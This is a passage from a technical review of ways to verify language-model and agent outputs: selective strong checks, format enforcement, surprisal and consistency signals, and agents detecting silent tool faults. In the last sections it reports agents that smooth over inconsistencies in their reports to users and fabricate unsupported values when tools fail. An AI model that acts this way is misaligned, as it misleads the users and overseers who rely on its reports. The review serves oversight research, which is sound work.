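### Experiments with SSV

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on problems from the MATH dataset and on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and a second model, DeepSeek-Chat, gave each one a score from 0 to 1. For mathematics, the strong check was GPT-4o, which compared the answer with a reference solution. For Sudoku, GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, and a program compared the digit with the puzzle's only solution. The score required a call to a second model for every answer or digit, so the results don't show how well SSV would work with token entropy as its score.

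Both error rates ended close to their targets. On Sudoku, they were 10.0% and 10.1%, with targets of 10%. On mathematics, they were between 4.3% and 5.3% at all three difficulty levels, with targets of 5%. The table shows how accuracy on Sudoku changed with the target.

| Method | Accuracy | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
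| SSV, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, 20% targets | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, SSV ran 46% fewer strong checks and lost 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. With targets of 5%, it ran 61% fewer and lost 2.1 points. The savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks per problem when everything was checked. Kiyani and colleagues compared SSV only with checking everything and checking nothing, so the experiments don't show how it compares with checking a random share.

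The quality of the scores explains much of the difference between easy and hard problems. The table reports sharpness as the average distance of the scores from 0.5, so the maximum sharpness is 0.5.

| MATH level | Correct answers | Sharpness | AUROC | Mean score, correct | Mean score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 92.2% | 0.467 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 3 (medium) | 82.7% | 0.448 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
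| 5 (hard) | 47.9% | 0.358 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

On easy problems, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and they ranked answers well. But wrong answers had an average score of 0.33. If their scores were also close to 0 or 1, roughly a third of the wrong answers must have scored close to 1. SSV would accept these answers unless it raised the threshold almost to 1.

The easy problems also show that a score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.089 on these problems. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an answer's score and its outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Giving every answer a score of 0.922, the share of correct answers, would have achieved a Brier score of 0.072 but would not have helped choose which answers to check.

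SSV can miss its targets by a wide margin when the score is worse. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, ran it with two small open models as scorers (1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters). With a target of 20%, it accepted 26% to 84% of the wrong answers on four datasets. On MATH, the small models gave wrong answers average scores of about 0.83 to 0.84, so wrong answers often looked as good as correct ones.

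This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee is very loose for a test this small. The MATH test had 400 problems with five candidate answers each, or at most 2,000 answers. Kiyani and colleagues also used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different levels of difficulty, which may partly explain why their error rates ended so close to the targets. An operator starting a new task wouldn't know which settings work well.

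Hajihashemi and Shen's own method met the 20% target on all four datasets. It combines the small model's score with agreement among the candidate answers and learns which of the two small models to use. Agreement can help when a small model scores answers too highly, but it would not detect an error that appears in all five candidates.

### When a check can change the decision

The cost formula assumes that the strong check is always right and that every false acceptance has the same cost. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its example, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago and is about to send a parcel there. The record's age and source are the same whether the parcel contains printed documents or something valuable, but the cost of a wrong delivery is very different. A signal computed from the record alone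 is therefore not enough for the agent to decide whether to check the address.

As an invented example, suppose the address has a 10% chance of being out of date and the check gives the right result 90% of the time. The probability that the address is out of date falls to 1.2% if the check confirms it and rises to 50% if the check contradicts it.

| Cost of a wrong delivery | After confirmation | After contradiction | Use of the check |
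|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Ship | Ship | None |
| Between 2 and 82 | Ship | Decline | Can change the decision |
| Above 82 | Decline | Decline | None |

If a wrong delivery costs less than 2, the expected loss from shipping is below 1 even when the check contradicts the address, so the agent should ship regardless. If it costs more than 82, the expected loss is above 1 even when the check confirms the address, so the agent should decline without running this check, though a more reliable one could still be useful. Between 2 and 82, the check must also cost less than it is expected to save.

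Wang and colleagues built a system that uses a weak signal to decide what to verify, and tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. The system spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same information.

### Choosing a check when a tool may be degraded

An operator with several checks also has to choose which one to run, and the best choice may depend on whether a tool is working properly. Suppose a coding agent can run tests on its code or ask an independent reviewer. The test runner uses fewer resources and catches more errors when it works, but it may depend on the same faulty tool as the code, and the operator can't see the fault directly.

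Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse a mathematical model of this problem. At each step, the tool is either healthy or degraded. A healthy tool becomes degraded with probability α, and a degraded one recovers with probability β. The controller sees only a warning, such as a mismatch between results, which appears with probability p if the tool is degraded and with a lower probability q if it is healthy. (In this model, α and q have different meanings from those in SSV.)

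The controller keeps a belief b, its probability that the tool is degraded. Before each new observation, it allows for a change in the tool:

b̄ = b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α.

If the warning appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′ = p b̄ / (p b̄ + q(1 − b̄)).

If the warning doesn't appear, the same formula applies with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. For example, suppose the belief that the tool is degraded is 10%, α and β are both 0.03, and the warning appears 90% of the time with a degraded tool and 2% of the time with a healthy one. Allowing for a possible change in the tool raises the belief to 12.4%. A warning then raises it to 86%, while no warning lowers it to 1.4%.

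Anand and Singh consider a choice between a fragile check and a robust one that takes more resources. They prove that the best choice switches at most once as the belief rises, from the fragile check to the robust one. The proof needs a condition that always holds if degradation affects only the check. The condition can fail if a degraded tool also causes many new errors at the current step, because the checks in this model catch only errors inherited from earlier steps. Using the robust check then brings less benefit just when the fragile one is least reliable.

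### The value of observing a signal

Knowing the state of the tool is useful only if it changes which check the operator chooses. Suppose the test runner costs 0.10 per output when healthy and 0.30 when degraded, the probability that it is degraded is 0.3, and a reviewer always costs 0.18 per output. These invented costs include the price of the check and the expected damage from errors it misses.

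- Without knowing the state, the runner has an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. That is less than 0.18, so the operator always uses the runner.
- Knowing the state, the operator uses the runner when it is healthy and the reviewer otherwise, for an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.124.

Knowing the state therefore saves 0.036 per output, so finding it out is worth at most that much to the operator. The saving is largest when the operator is least sure which check to use. In this example, the runner and the reviewer have the same expected cost when the probability of degradation is 40%, and knowing the state would then save 0.048. At a probability of 5%, it would save only 0.006.

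An imperfect warning saves less. The table keeps the same costs and the 30% probability of degradation.

| Warning appears if degraded | Warning appears if healthy | Saving per output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.031 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.001 |
| 40% | 30% | 0 |

The warning in the last row is informative because it raises the probability of degradation from 30% to 36%. But 36% is still below the 40% threshold, so the operator would use the runner with or without the warning. A weak signal is enough to direct checks only if it can move the probability across a threshold.

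Anand and Singh simulated six scenarios of 300,000 steps each. The controller could choose no check, the test runner, a reviewer, or repeated sampling, which used 0, 0.35, 0.70 and 1.50 units of budget respectively. Anand and Singh compared the controller with the best fixed random mixture of these options that used the same budget on average. The results can be compared only within a scenario, because budget use differed between scenarios.

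| Scenario | Errors, controller | Errors, fixed mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning (90% and 2%) | 13.7% | 18.3% | 0.0452 |
| Weaker warning (50% and 2%) | 13.9% | 17.8% | 0.0385 |
| Degradation also causes new errors | 17.6% | 21.3% | 0.0374 |
| Fewer inherited errors | 13.9% | 15.1% | 0.0128 |
| Uninformative warning | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0 |
| Runner only slightly degraded | 18.5% | 18.5% | 0 |

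The gain ranged from 0 to 4.52 percentage points. It was zero in two cases. In the first, the warning was equally likely with a healthy and a degraded tool, so it never changed the controller's belief or choice. In the second, the degraded runner kept 80% of its ability to catch errors. The runner was then the best check whether it was healthy or degraded, so even an accurate warning made no difference.

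Anand and Singh used no language model in their simulations and set the prices and error rates by hand. The controller also knew exactly how often warnings appear in each state and how often the tool changes. The results therefore show when a signal could help, but not how much a real system would gain. The model also assumes that the choice of check affects neither later errors nor the warnings. In a real agent, running the tests may reveal that the test runner is broken, which would be a further reason to run them.

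To use such a controller, an operator would have to estimate the warning rates from past runs where the tool's state is known. Random strong checks like those in SSV could provide some of these runs. But if the tool is rarely degraded, even a large random sample would contain few cases of degradation, and the estimate of how often the warning appears in those cases would be imprecise.

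## Whether a valid format says anything about the content

A format check parses an output and then validates it against the schema. Parsing catches a missing bracket, and validation catches a quantity written as a word. The schema is the same for every customer, so it contains nothing about what a particular customer asked for.

An operator can run these tests on a finished output or build them into generation. Constrained decoding does the latter. At each position, software works out which tokens the schema allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. If the model gave a token probability p, its new probability is

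p′ = p / Z if the schema allows the token, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. Suppose that after "quantity" the model gives 0.6 to the digit 2, 0.2 to the digit 1 and 0.2 to a quotation mark, which would begin the word "two". The schema requires a number, so Z is 0.8, and the digits rise to 0.75 and 0.25. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this guarantees neither that the output is correct nor that it ever finishes. An output that reaches the length limit halfway through a record is still invalid.

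By Bayes' rule, the probability that a valid output is wrong is

P(wrong | valid) = P(wrong) × P(valid | wrong) / P(valid).

If enforcement makes every output valid, the last two probabilities are both 1, so the format check has zero recall and the operator learns nothing from it.

### Restaurant orders

The order for two avocado bowls comes from OrderBench, Li's benchmark of 300 restaurant requests in ten categories. Four open models answered each request twice, first with the schema only described in the prompt and then with the provider also enforcing it. An order counts as correct only if the items, sizes, quantities, changes and stated dietary needs all match the reference exactly. The counts below were calculated from the paper's percentages.

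| Model | Schema | Invalid orders | Wrong orders | Most errors a format check could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | In prompt | 0 | 51 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Enforced | 0 | 56 | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | In prompt | 0 | 206 | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Enforced | 0 | 208 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | In prompt | 94 | 205 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Enforced | 0 | 192 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | In prompt | 25 | 300 | 8% |
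| Gemma-2-2B | Enforced | 0 | 294 | 0% |

The 46% for Llama assumes that all 94 invalid orders were also wrong. Even then, 111 of its 206 valid orders (54%) would be wrong, compared with 68% of all its orders. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 never produced an invalid order, so the check was useless for them even without enforcement.

Some of these errors are minor, such as leaving out a default size. Li therefore also counts unsafe acceptances, where the model accepts an order that the kitchen must not make, for example because of an allergy or an unavailable item. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS had no unsafe acceptances. The rate was 8.3% of all requests for Llama, 14.3% for Qwen3 and 41.7% for Gemma. These errors all occurred in five of the ten categories, and Gemma accepted an unsafe order on 125 of the 150 requests in those categories.

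Two of Qwen3's errors show which mistakes a better schema could prevent. One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", and the model accepted fries with cheese sauce. Another asked for a classic burger with pineapple, which the restaurant doesn't offer, and the model accepted that too. A schema that lists the permitted additions for each dish would exclude the pineapple but not the cheese sauce, since another customer may order the same thing without any problem. Catching the cheese sauce error requires a rule that compares the order with the customer's stated needs, like the policy checks described earlier.

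Whether the operator learns about the pineapple depends on when the schema is applied. If it is applied to the finished order, the order would fail the check, and the restaurant could ask the customer what they meant. Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model writes, so the model can't write "pineapple". It might ask for clarification, but it might also write a permitted topping that the customer never requested, and that order would be valid.

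Enforcement reduced unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. The share of correct orders rose from 0% to 2% for Gemma and didn't change detectably for the other three models. The requests are synthetic and the menu has only seven items, so these rates don't predict how often a real ordering system would fail.

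### Records extracted from documents

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between validity and correctness in 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to extract facts from the text of encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. The prompt contained the schema, but nothing enforced it. Value accuracy is the share of fields in the reference record that the output matches exactly. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy for each source.

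| Source | Records | Model | Valid outputs | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

Invalid outputs score zero for value accuracy, but this explains little of the gap. About 28% of the values in Gemini's valid outputs for meetings were correct. GPT-5.4 produced valid output for 99.97% of the passages, yet fewer than half of its records were correct in every field.

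Exact matching understates the models' accuracy. It counts "First of December" as wrong if the reference has "December 1st", and a correct list as wrong if the order differs. Gemini scores 46% on the meetings under a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. Other mismatches are real errors. In one meeting, the team discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35", which no format check could catch.

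Singh and colleagues work for the company behind Interfaze-Beta, a model built for this kind of extraction, so they have a commercial interest in showing that extraction is difficult. But the gap between validity and accuracy appears for every model, including their own, which ranked sixth of the 21. For passages, 97.5% of its outputs were valid, and its value accuracy was 82.1%.

Validity is also a poor guide for choosing a model. On the meetings, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B produced valid output 99.1% of the time, more often than Gemini, but its value accuracy was only 15.2%.

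In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had 22 open models turn 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave requests and support tickets, into JSON. When they enforced a schema that the prompt already contained, outright failures fell from 1,597 to 18. Wrong values and superfluous fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and the number of fully correct outputs fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. The number of outputs that parsed but contained an error therefore rose by 1,724. On balance, enforcement replaced failures that a parser would have caught with errors that it couldn't catch. One small model family, Phi-3, had particular trouble without enforcement, so the effect would be smaller for models that rarely break the format.

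### Whether forcing a format lowers accuracy

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measures the share of all outputs that satisfy the schema but contain a wrong answer. For three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, enforcing the schema raised this share from 49.5% to 88.9% on short reasoning problems, while the share of outputs that satisfied the schema rose from 61.5% to 100%. Much of the increase was unavoidable, because a wrong answer in broken JSON becomes a wrong answer in valid JSON. But the share of correct answers, including those in broken JSON, also fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

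In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries, and every entry was valid with and without format enforcement. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced an entry of 180 minutes. An operator who tracked only validity would have missed the sixfold rise in the error rate.

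These are very small models. Researchers also disagree about whether the loss comes from enforcing a format or from asking for one at all. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions in mathematics, science and logic, and the researchers scored an answer even if its format was broken.

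| Format | Valid outputs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None requested | – | 61.5% |
| Requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking the model for a specific format. Enforcing the format raised validity by more than 36 percentage points but did not raise accuracy. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

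Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when the provider enforced formats other than JSON. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points with enforced XML, partly because it produced valid XML with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points across three open models, while enforcing it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model, so operators have to measure it on their own models.

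Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement can't lower accuracy in a fair comparison, one that holds the prompt, the expected format and any earlier reasoning constant. At each step, enforcement divides the probability of the correct answer by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Z is never more than 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. In their tests on open models with up to 27 billion parameters, enforced outputs matched or beat unenforced ones. The gains were largest when the schema contained facts about the answer, for example that it has exactly four letters.

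Part of the disagreement is about scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in an unusable format as wrong. If we score Ray's results on the short problems that way, enforcing the format lowers accuracy only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

This can't explain the calendar result, because all the entries were usable. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, but a calendar entry can be written correctly in several ways. If the software blocks the spacing or field order that the model would have used, the model may have to produce a less familiar sequence. Ray doesn't test this explanation.

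Holding the reasoning constant also rules out a common cause of errors. A schema with only an answer field may leave the model no room to work out the answer. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of hard mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning. When it had to respond with a function call, it usually wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy fell to 10%.

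### How enforcement can hide a warning

Enforcing a format can turn visible failures into wrong answers in a valid format, even if it doesn't make any correct answer less likely. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The model picks each digit at random. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid.

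Without enforcement, each string has a probability of 1/32, and 15 of every 32 outputs are invalid on average. With enforcement, a first digit of 0 forces all the others to be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2, while the other valid strings stay at 1/32. If the correct string is 10110, the model is still right only 1/32 of the time, but it now gives the wrong answer 00000 half the time, and the parser accepts it.

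The rescaled probabilities also make this answer look confident. Each forced zero has a probability of 1 after rescaling, so token entropy computed from the rescaled probabilities is zero at those positions. Z, which is 1/2 at each of the four forced positions, still reflects the conflict. A low Z means the model was likely to break the format, so Z might be a useful signal that takes little compute and isn't erased by enforcing the format. Nguyen and colleagues use Z in their proof but don't test whether it predicts errors, and an operator would need access to the decoder to read it.

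### What a format failure shows

When the format isn't enforced, a format failure is always a real fault, because the receiving program can't use the output. It may also be a sign that the request is difficult for the model. Many systems discard this information by asking the model again until the output is valid, and the accepted output then looks the same as one that was valid on the first try.

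Some evidence links format failures to difficulty. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program failed to extract an answer from 3.6% of a small Llama model's responses to easy science questions, compared with 36.4% for graduate-level ones. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) found that parsing errors became more common as grid puzzles grew larger. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 500 responses. The 1.3% that couldn't be parsed contained several contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly.

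A sudden rise in format failures can also reveal a fault in the system. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), around 10% of outputs in a long task typically broke the format, but the rate for one Gemma model rose to 100% when its context window was full.

Other failures seem to depend mainly on the format itself. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Llama model judged scientific claims using either short codes or full labels. On the same claims, 2.4% of its responses were invalid with codes and 14.9% with labels. On another dataset, codes caused more failures than labels. *Pramana* (2026) found no link between format failures and difficulty, but it had only ten examples.

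Comparing easy and hard question sets also can't show whether an invalid output is more likely to be wrong than a valid output from the same set. Ray's results allow a more direct comparison because they include correct answers inside invalid JSON. The table pools the outputs that the three small models produced without enforcement.

| Task | Correct among valid outputs | Correct among invalid outputs |
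|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 10% | 43% |
| True-or-false logic | 82% | 14% |
| All five tasks | 20% | 20% |

Across all tasks combined, format failures did not predict wrong answers. They strongly predicted wrong answers on the logic problems, but on arithmetic the valid outputs were more likely to be wrong. The figures combine three models, so some of these differences may exist because one model is both more accurate and worse at JSON than another. They don't show how well format failures would predict wrong answers for any single model.

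### An experiment to measure the leftover value

To find out, an operator could run the following experiment on one model and one task with known answers:

1. Have the model answer each request with the schema in the prompt but no enforcement, and record the token entropy and whether the output is valid.
2. Have it answer the same requests with enforcement, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Compare the error rate in the second round between requests that produced invalid output in the first round and those that produced valid output.
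4. Repeat the comparison among requests with similar token entropy, to see whether a format failure adds anything to an uncertainty signal.

Every request has a usable answer after the second round, so the comparison measures whether an earlier format failure predicts an error that the format check can no longer detect. The comparison must be run separately for each model and task because the direction of the relationship can reverse, as it did in Ray's results.

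Testing whether format failures predict wrong answers takes many requests when a model rarely breaks the format. If 5% of first outputs are invalid, 2,000 requests yield only 100 failures. If 30% of those 100 requests had wrong answers, compared with 20% of the others, the difference would be about twice its standard error.

Existing data could provide a first estimate. Li ran the same 300 requests with and without format enforcement, and Llama-3.1-8B produced invalid output for 94 of them without it. Comparing the error rate of its enforced orders for those 94 requests with the rate for the other 206 could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. Lee and colleagues have about 110,000 pairs of free and formatted answers, enough for separate estimates for many models and tasks.

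If format failures predict errors, an operator could first generate each output without enforcing the format, then send any request whose output has an invalid format to a strong check. This takes little extra computation when failures are rare, since only those requests need a second output.

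## Whether disagreement between steps exposes a faulty result

A cross-step check compares each new result in an agent's run with the information already there. By the fifth step, that may include the customer's own words, an account record and the results of several tools. Unlike a schema, this information is specific to the request, so the check can catch some faults that leave the format intact. It works only if the faulty result contradicts something else in the run.

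### How to compute the signal

The simplest check compares two values that should match, such as the payment card on a customer's profile and the one on an order. Code can do this only if someone has specified which fields describe the same thing.

Other checks test whether several values are consistent with each other. An invoice's items should add up to its total, and a car can't hold more fuel than its tank. If an invoice lists items at €40 and €25 and a total of €75, something is wrong, but the sum doesn't show whether the error is in a price, the total or a missing line.

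If nobody has written down the fields or constraints, an operator can measure a result's surprisal, which is the negative log-probability that a language model assigns to its text given the run so far. A correct result can also have high surprisal, for example when a parcel arrives days early.

### Why later steps agree with an early mistake

Suppose a customer wants three nights in a hotel for at most €300. A tool returns an outdated price of €80 a night, while the real price is €110. The agent calculates a total of €240, concludes that the trip is within budget, books the hotel and repeats the €240 total in its summary. All of these steps agree with one another, even though the customer owes €330.

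When a tool returns the wrong hotel price, the later steps agree with one another because they all use that price, so their agreement is no evidence that it is right. If 10% of the tool's prices are wrong, a price still has a 10% chance of being wrong after ten consistent calculations based on it. Agreement with a separate source, such as the hotel's own confirmation, does provide evidence. If the confirmation would match a correct price 98% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, a match lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 0.2%.

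Whether disagreement between steps exposes a faulty value depends on how many independent sources give that value, and even a long run may contain only one. Token entropy is unlikely to help either, because the agent only has to copy the €80 from the tool's result.

### Surprise at a tool's result

Xu and colleagues measured surprisal at the moment a tool's result enters the run. They used the retail part of τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated shop customers, and selected 53 tasks in which the agent fetches an order partway through. They replaced the order record with one of three faulty results:

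- an error message,
- a record with a false payment ID, which was well formed but didn't belong to the customer,
- a record with a false order status, which was one of the seven statuses that the schema allows.

The open model Qwen3-8B then scored each result x, with n tokens, in two ways:

S₀ = −(1/n) log P(x | schema)

S₁ = −(1/n) log P(x | schema and run so far)

The gap, G = S₁ − S₀, was negative for all 53 correct results because the run so far makes a correct record easier to predict. A contradiction should raise G towards zero. In an invented example, a correct record has S₀ = 1.0 and S₁ = 0.2, so G is −0.8. A false payment ID might leave S₀ at 1.0 but raise S₁ to 0.3, so G rises to −0.7. The change is small because both scores average over the whole record and only one field is wrong.

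Xu and colleagues also calculated the probability of each of the agent's 17 possible next actions (calling one of 16 tools or replying to the customer). The entropy over these actions ranges from zero to 2.83 nats (log 17). Unlike token entropy, it excludes uncertainty about wording.

The table compares each faulty result with the correct result at the same point in the same task. The last row leaves out tasks in which the model was already almost certain of its next action.

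| | Error message | False payment ID | False order status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ rose | 53 of 53 | 18 of 37 | 25 of 46 |
| G rose | 45 of 53 | 30 of 37 | 26 of 46 |
| Likeliest action changed | 15 of 22 | 0 of 16 | 6 of 20 |

The schema alone was enough to expose the error message but not either false record, for which about half of the scores rose, as they would by chance. The gap detected the false payment ID in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct ID appeared earlier in the run. It never rose in the other six tasks, where the agent had not yet fetched the customer's profile. The gap hardly responded to the false order status. The model would have had to compare that status with the customer's description of the order or the shop's policy to find the contradiction.

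Action entropy was a poor signal of faulty results. With correct results, its median was about 0.005 nats, so nearly all the probability was on one next action. Among the 22 tasks with some initial uncertainty, an error message lowered entropy below 0.01 nats in 15, and the probability mostly moved to reading the order again. An operator who watches for high entropy would miss this fault, although it is the easiest one to detect. The false status raised entropy sharply in a few tasks, once by 1.20 nats, but in 8 of 20 tasks entropy fell below 0.01 nats.

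The false status had the weakest surprisal signal and the most worrying effect on the agent's actions. Counting the faulty step and those after it, the false status changed the most likely action 15 times, nine times to a tool that changes the database and never to one that rereads data. The error message changed it 28 times, 16 of them to a rereading tool. An operator can reduce the risk of a wrong change by having code reread the order just before any change, as a deterministic policy gate does. This helps if the fault was temporary, but a persistent fault would return the same false status.

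The false values also did not consistently raise the surprisal of later results. Those results were correct, because the database was unchanged, and some could have contradicted the false value. One step after a false payment ID, G was higher than normal in 18 of the 37 tasks that continued, and one step after a false status, in 22 of 45. One step after the error message, it was still higher in all 51. An operator using this signal would therefore have to act when the faulty result arrives.

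The counts in the table also make the method look better than it would be in practice. Each one compares a faulty result with the correct version of the same result, which an operator wouldn't have. An alarm would need a threshold on G itself, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many correct results it would flag. They tested one small model on one kind of record. Because they replayed a fixed sequence of actions, the results also don't show how often a fault would make a task fail.

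### Answers that are coherent only separately

Constraints can expose a problem even when no tool has failed. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), early versions of which appeared at ICML 2026 workshops, gives an example in which one component of an agent estimates a 60% chance that the Republican wins an election and another estimates a 60% chance that the Democrat wins. Either estimate could be right, but if exactly one of the two candidates must win, they can't both be, because they add up to 120%.

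Kotawala measures the conflict by the distance from the agent's numbers to the nearest numbers that satisfy the constraint. If exactly one of m outcomes must occur, this distance, called the residual, is

ε = |p₁ + … + pₘ − 1| / √m,

as long as the correction doesn't push a probability below zero. For the election it is 0.2/√2, or 0.14, and the nearest consistent numbers are 50% and 50%. In another example, four components each estimate the chance that the year's largest flotation of an American AI start-up will come from one particular sector. Their estimates add up to 250%, which gives a residual of 0.75.

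To find out how common such conflicts are, Kotawala took 1,876 groups of logically related questions and assigned each question at random to one of four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. A program had first corrected each model's answers so that they were consistent within each group. When answers from the different models were combined, the residual was above zero in 94% of groups where exactly one outcome had to occur and in 33% of groups about whether two events would both happen. With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the share for the first type of group rose to 97.8%, but the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072. With four outcomes, a residual of 0.072 means the probabilities add up to about 114% or 86%.

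Most of these tests simulate an agent by mixing answers at random. In a smaller test, a planner model chose which model should answer each question, and the residual was above zero in all 20 groups. Some conflict remained when copies of a single model answered all the questions, so differences between models explain only part of the conflict.

An operator can compute the residual at run time from the agent's numbers and the declared constraints, in about a millisecond. Estimates based on a few samples are noisy, however, so Kotawala adds a test that accumulates evidence over many steps. It starts with a score of 1 and at each step multiplies it by

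exp(λ(ε² − m/4K) − λ²m/2K),

where K is the number of samples behind each estimate and λ is a positive number that the operator chooses. The term m/4K allows for sampling noise. If the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

That protection makes the test insensitive to small conflicts. With four outcomes and the eight samples Kotawala used, the noise allowance is 0.125, but the average residual of 0.118 squares to only 0.014. A conflict that stayed at that size would lower the score at every step and never trigger an alarm. Detecting it would take at least 72 samples per estimate. The test therefore suits large, persistent conflicts, and smaller ones have to be judged step by step.

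A residual above zero means that at least one number is wrong, but doesn't identify which. Kotawala found that losses on simulated bets rose with the residual, so a large one is a good reason to run a strong check. A residual of zero is much weaker evidence, because estimates of 90% and 10% are consistent even if the true chances are the reverse. Someone must also declare which numbers belong together for the method to work. For the hotel booking, €80 a night and €240 in total would satisfy a rule that the total equals three times the nightly price.

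### Whether agents notice silent faults

An agent reads every tool result anyway, so it could check for disagreement between steps itself. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, using 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks in a simulated environment, such as booking travel or managing files. The models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. A silent fault left the format intact but changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

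A separate model labelled whether the agent treated the result as a problem, based on what the agent wrote next. An agent that changed its approach without comment therefore counted as not noticing the problem.

| Condition | Agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Tool unavailable | 91.2% |
| Parameter renamed, with an error message | 91.2% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% |
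| No fault | 26.8% |

For the three faults that produced an error message, agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials. For silent faults, they did so in 58.8% of trials, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If those false reports are equally common when a fault is present, agents detected only about 44% of the silent faults that they would not have flagged anyway.

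The false reports also make such warnings hard to use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tool results contain a silent fault. At the rates in the table, agents would flag about 29 of the 50 faulty results and about 255 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

Some of the clues Kraishan describes are contradictions between steps that simple code could find, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it. In some trials, the agent smoothed over such an inconsistency in its report to the user.

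Comparing the final state of the system doesn't expose these faults either. After a silent fault, agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. A wrong value that the agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing the database.

In Kraishan's comparison, models trained to reason before answering recovered about as often as versions from the same families that don't reason at length. The reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the difference in reporting was clear mainly for Qwen.

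### How incomplete data becomes a wrong answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied how faults affect an agent's final answer. They injected nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs, in which four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases. They call an answer a fabrication if it states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often, in 5.5% of runs, and Llama-3.1-8B most often, in 25.9%.

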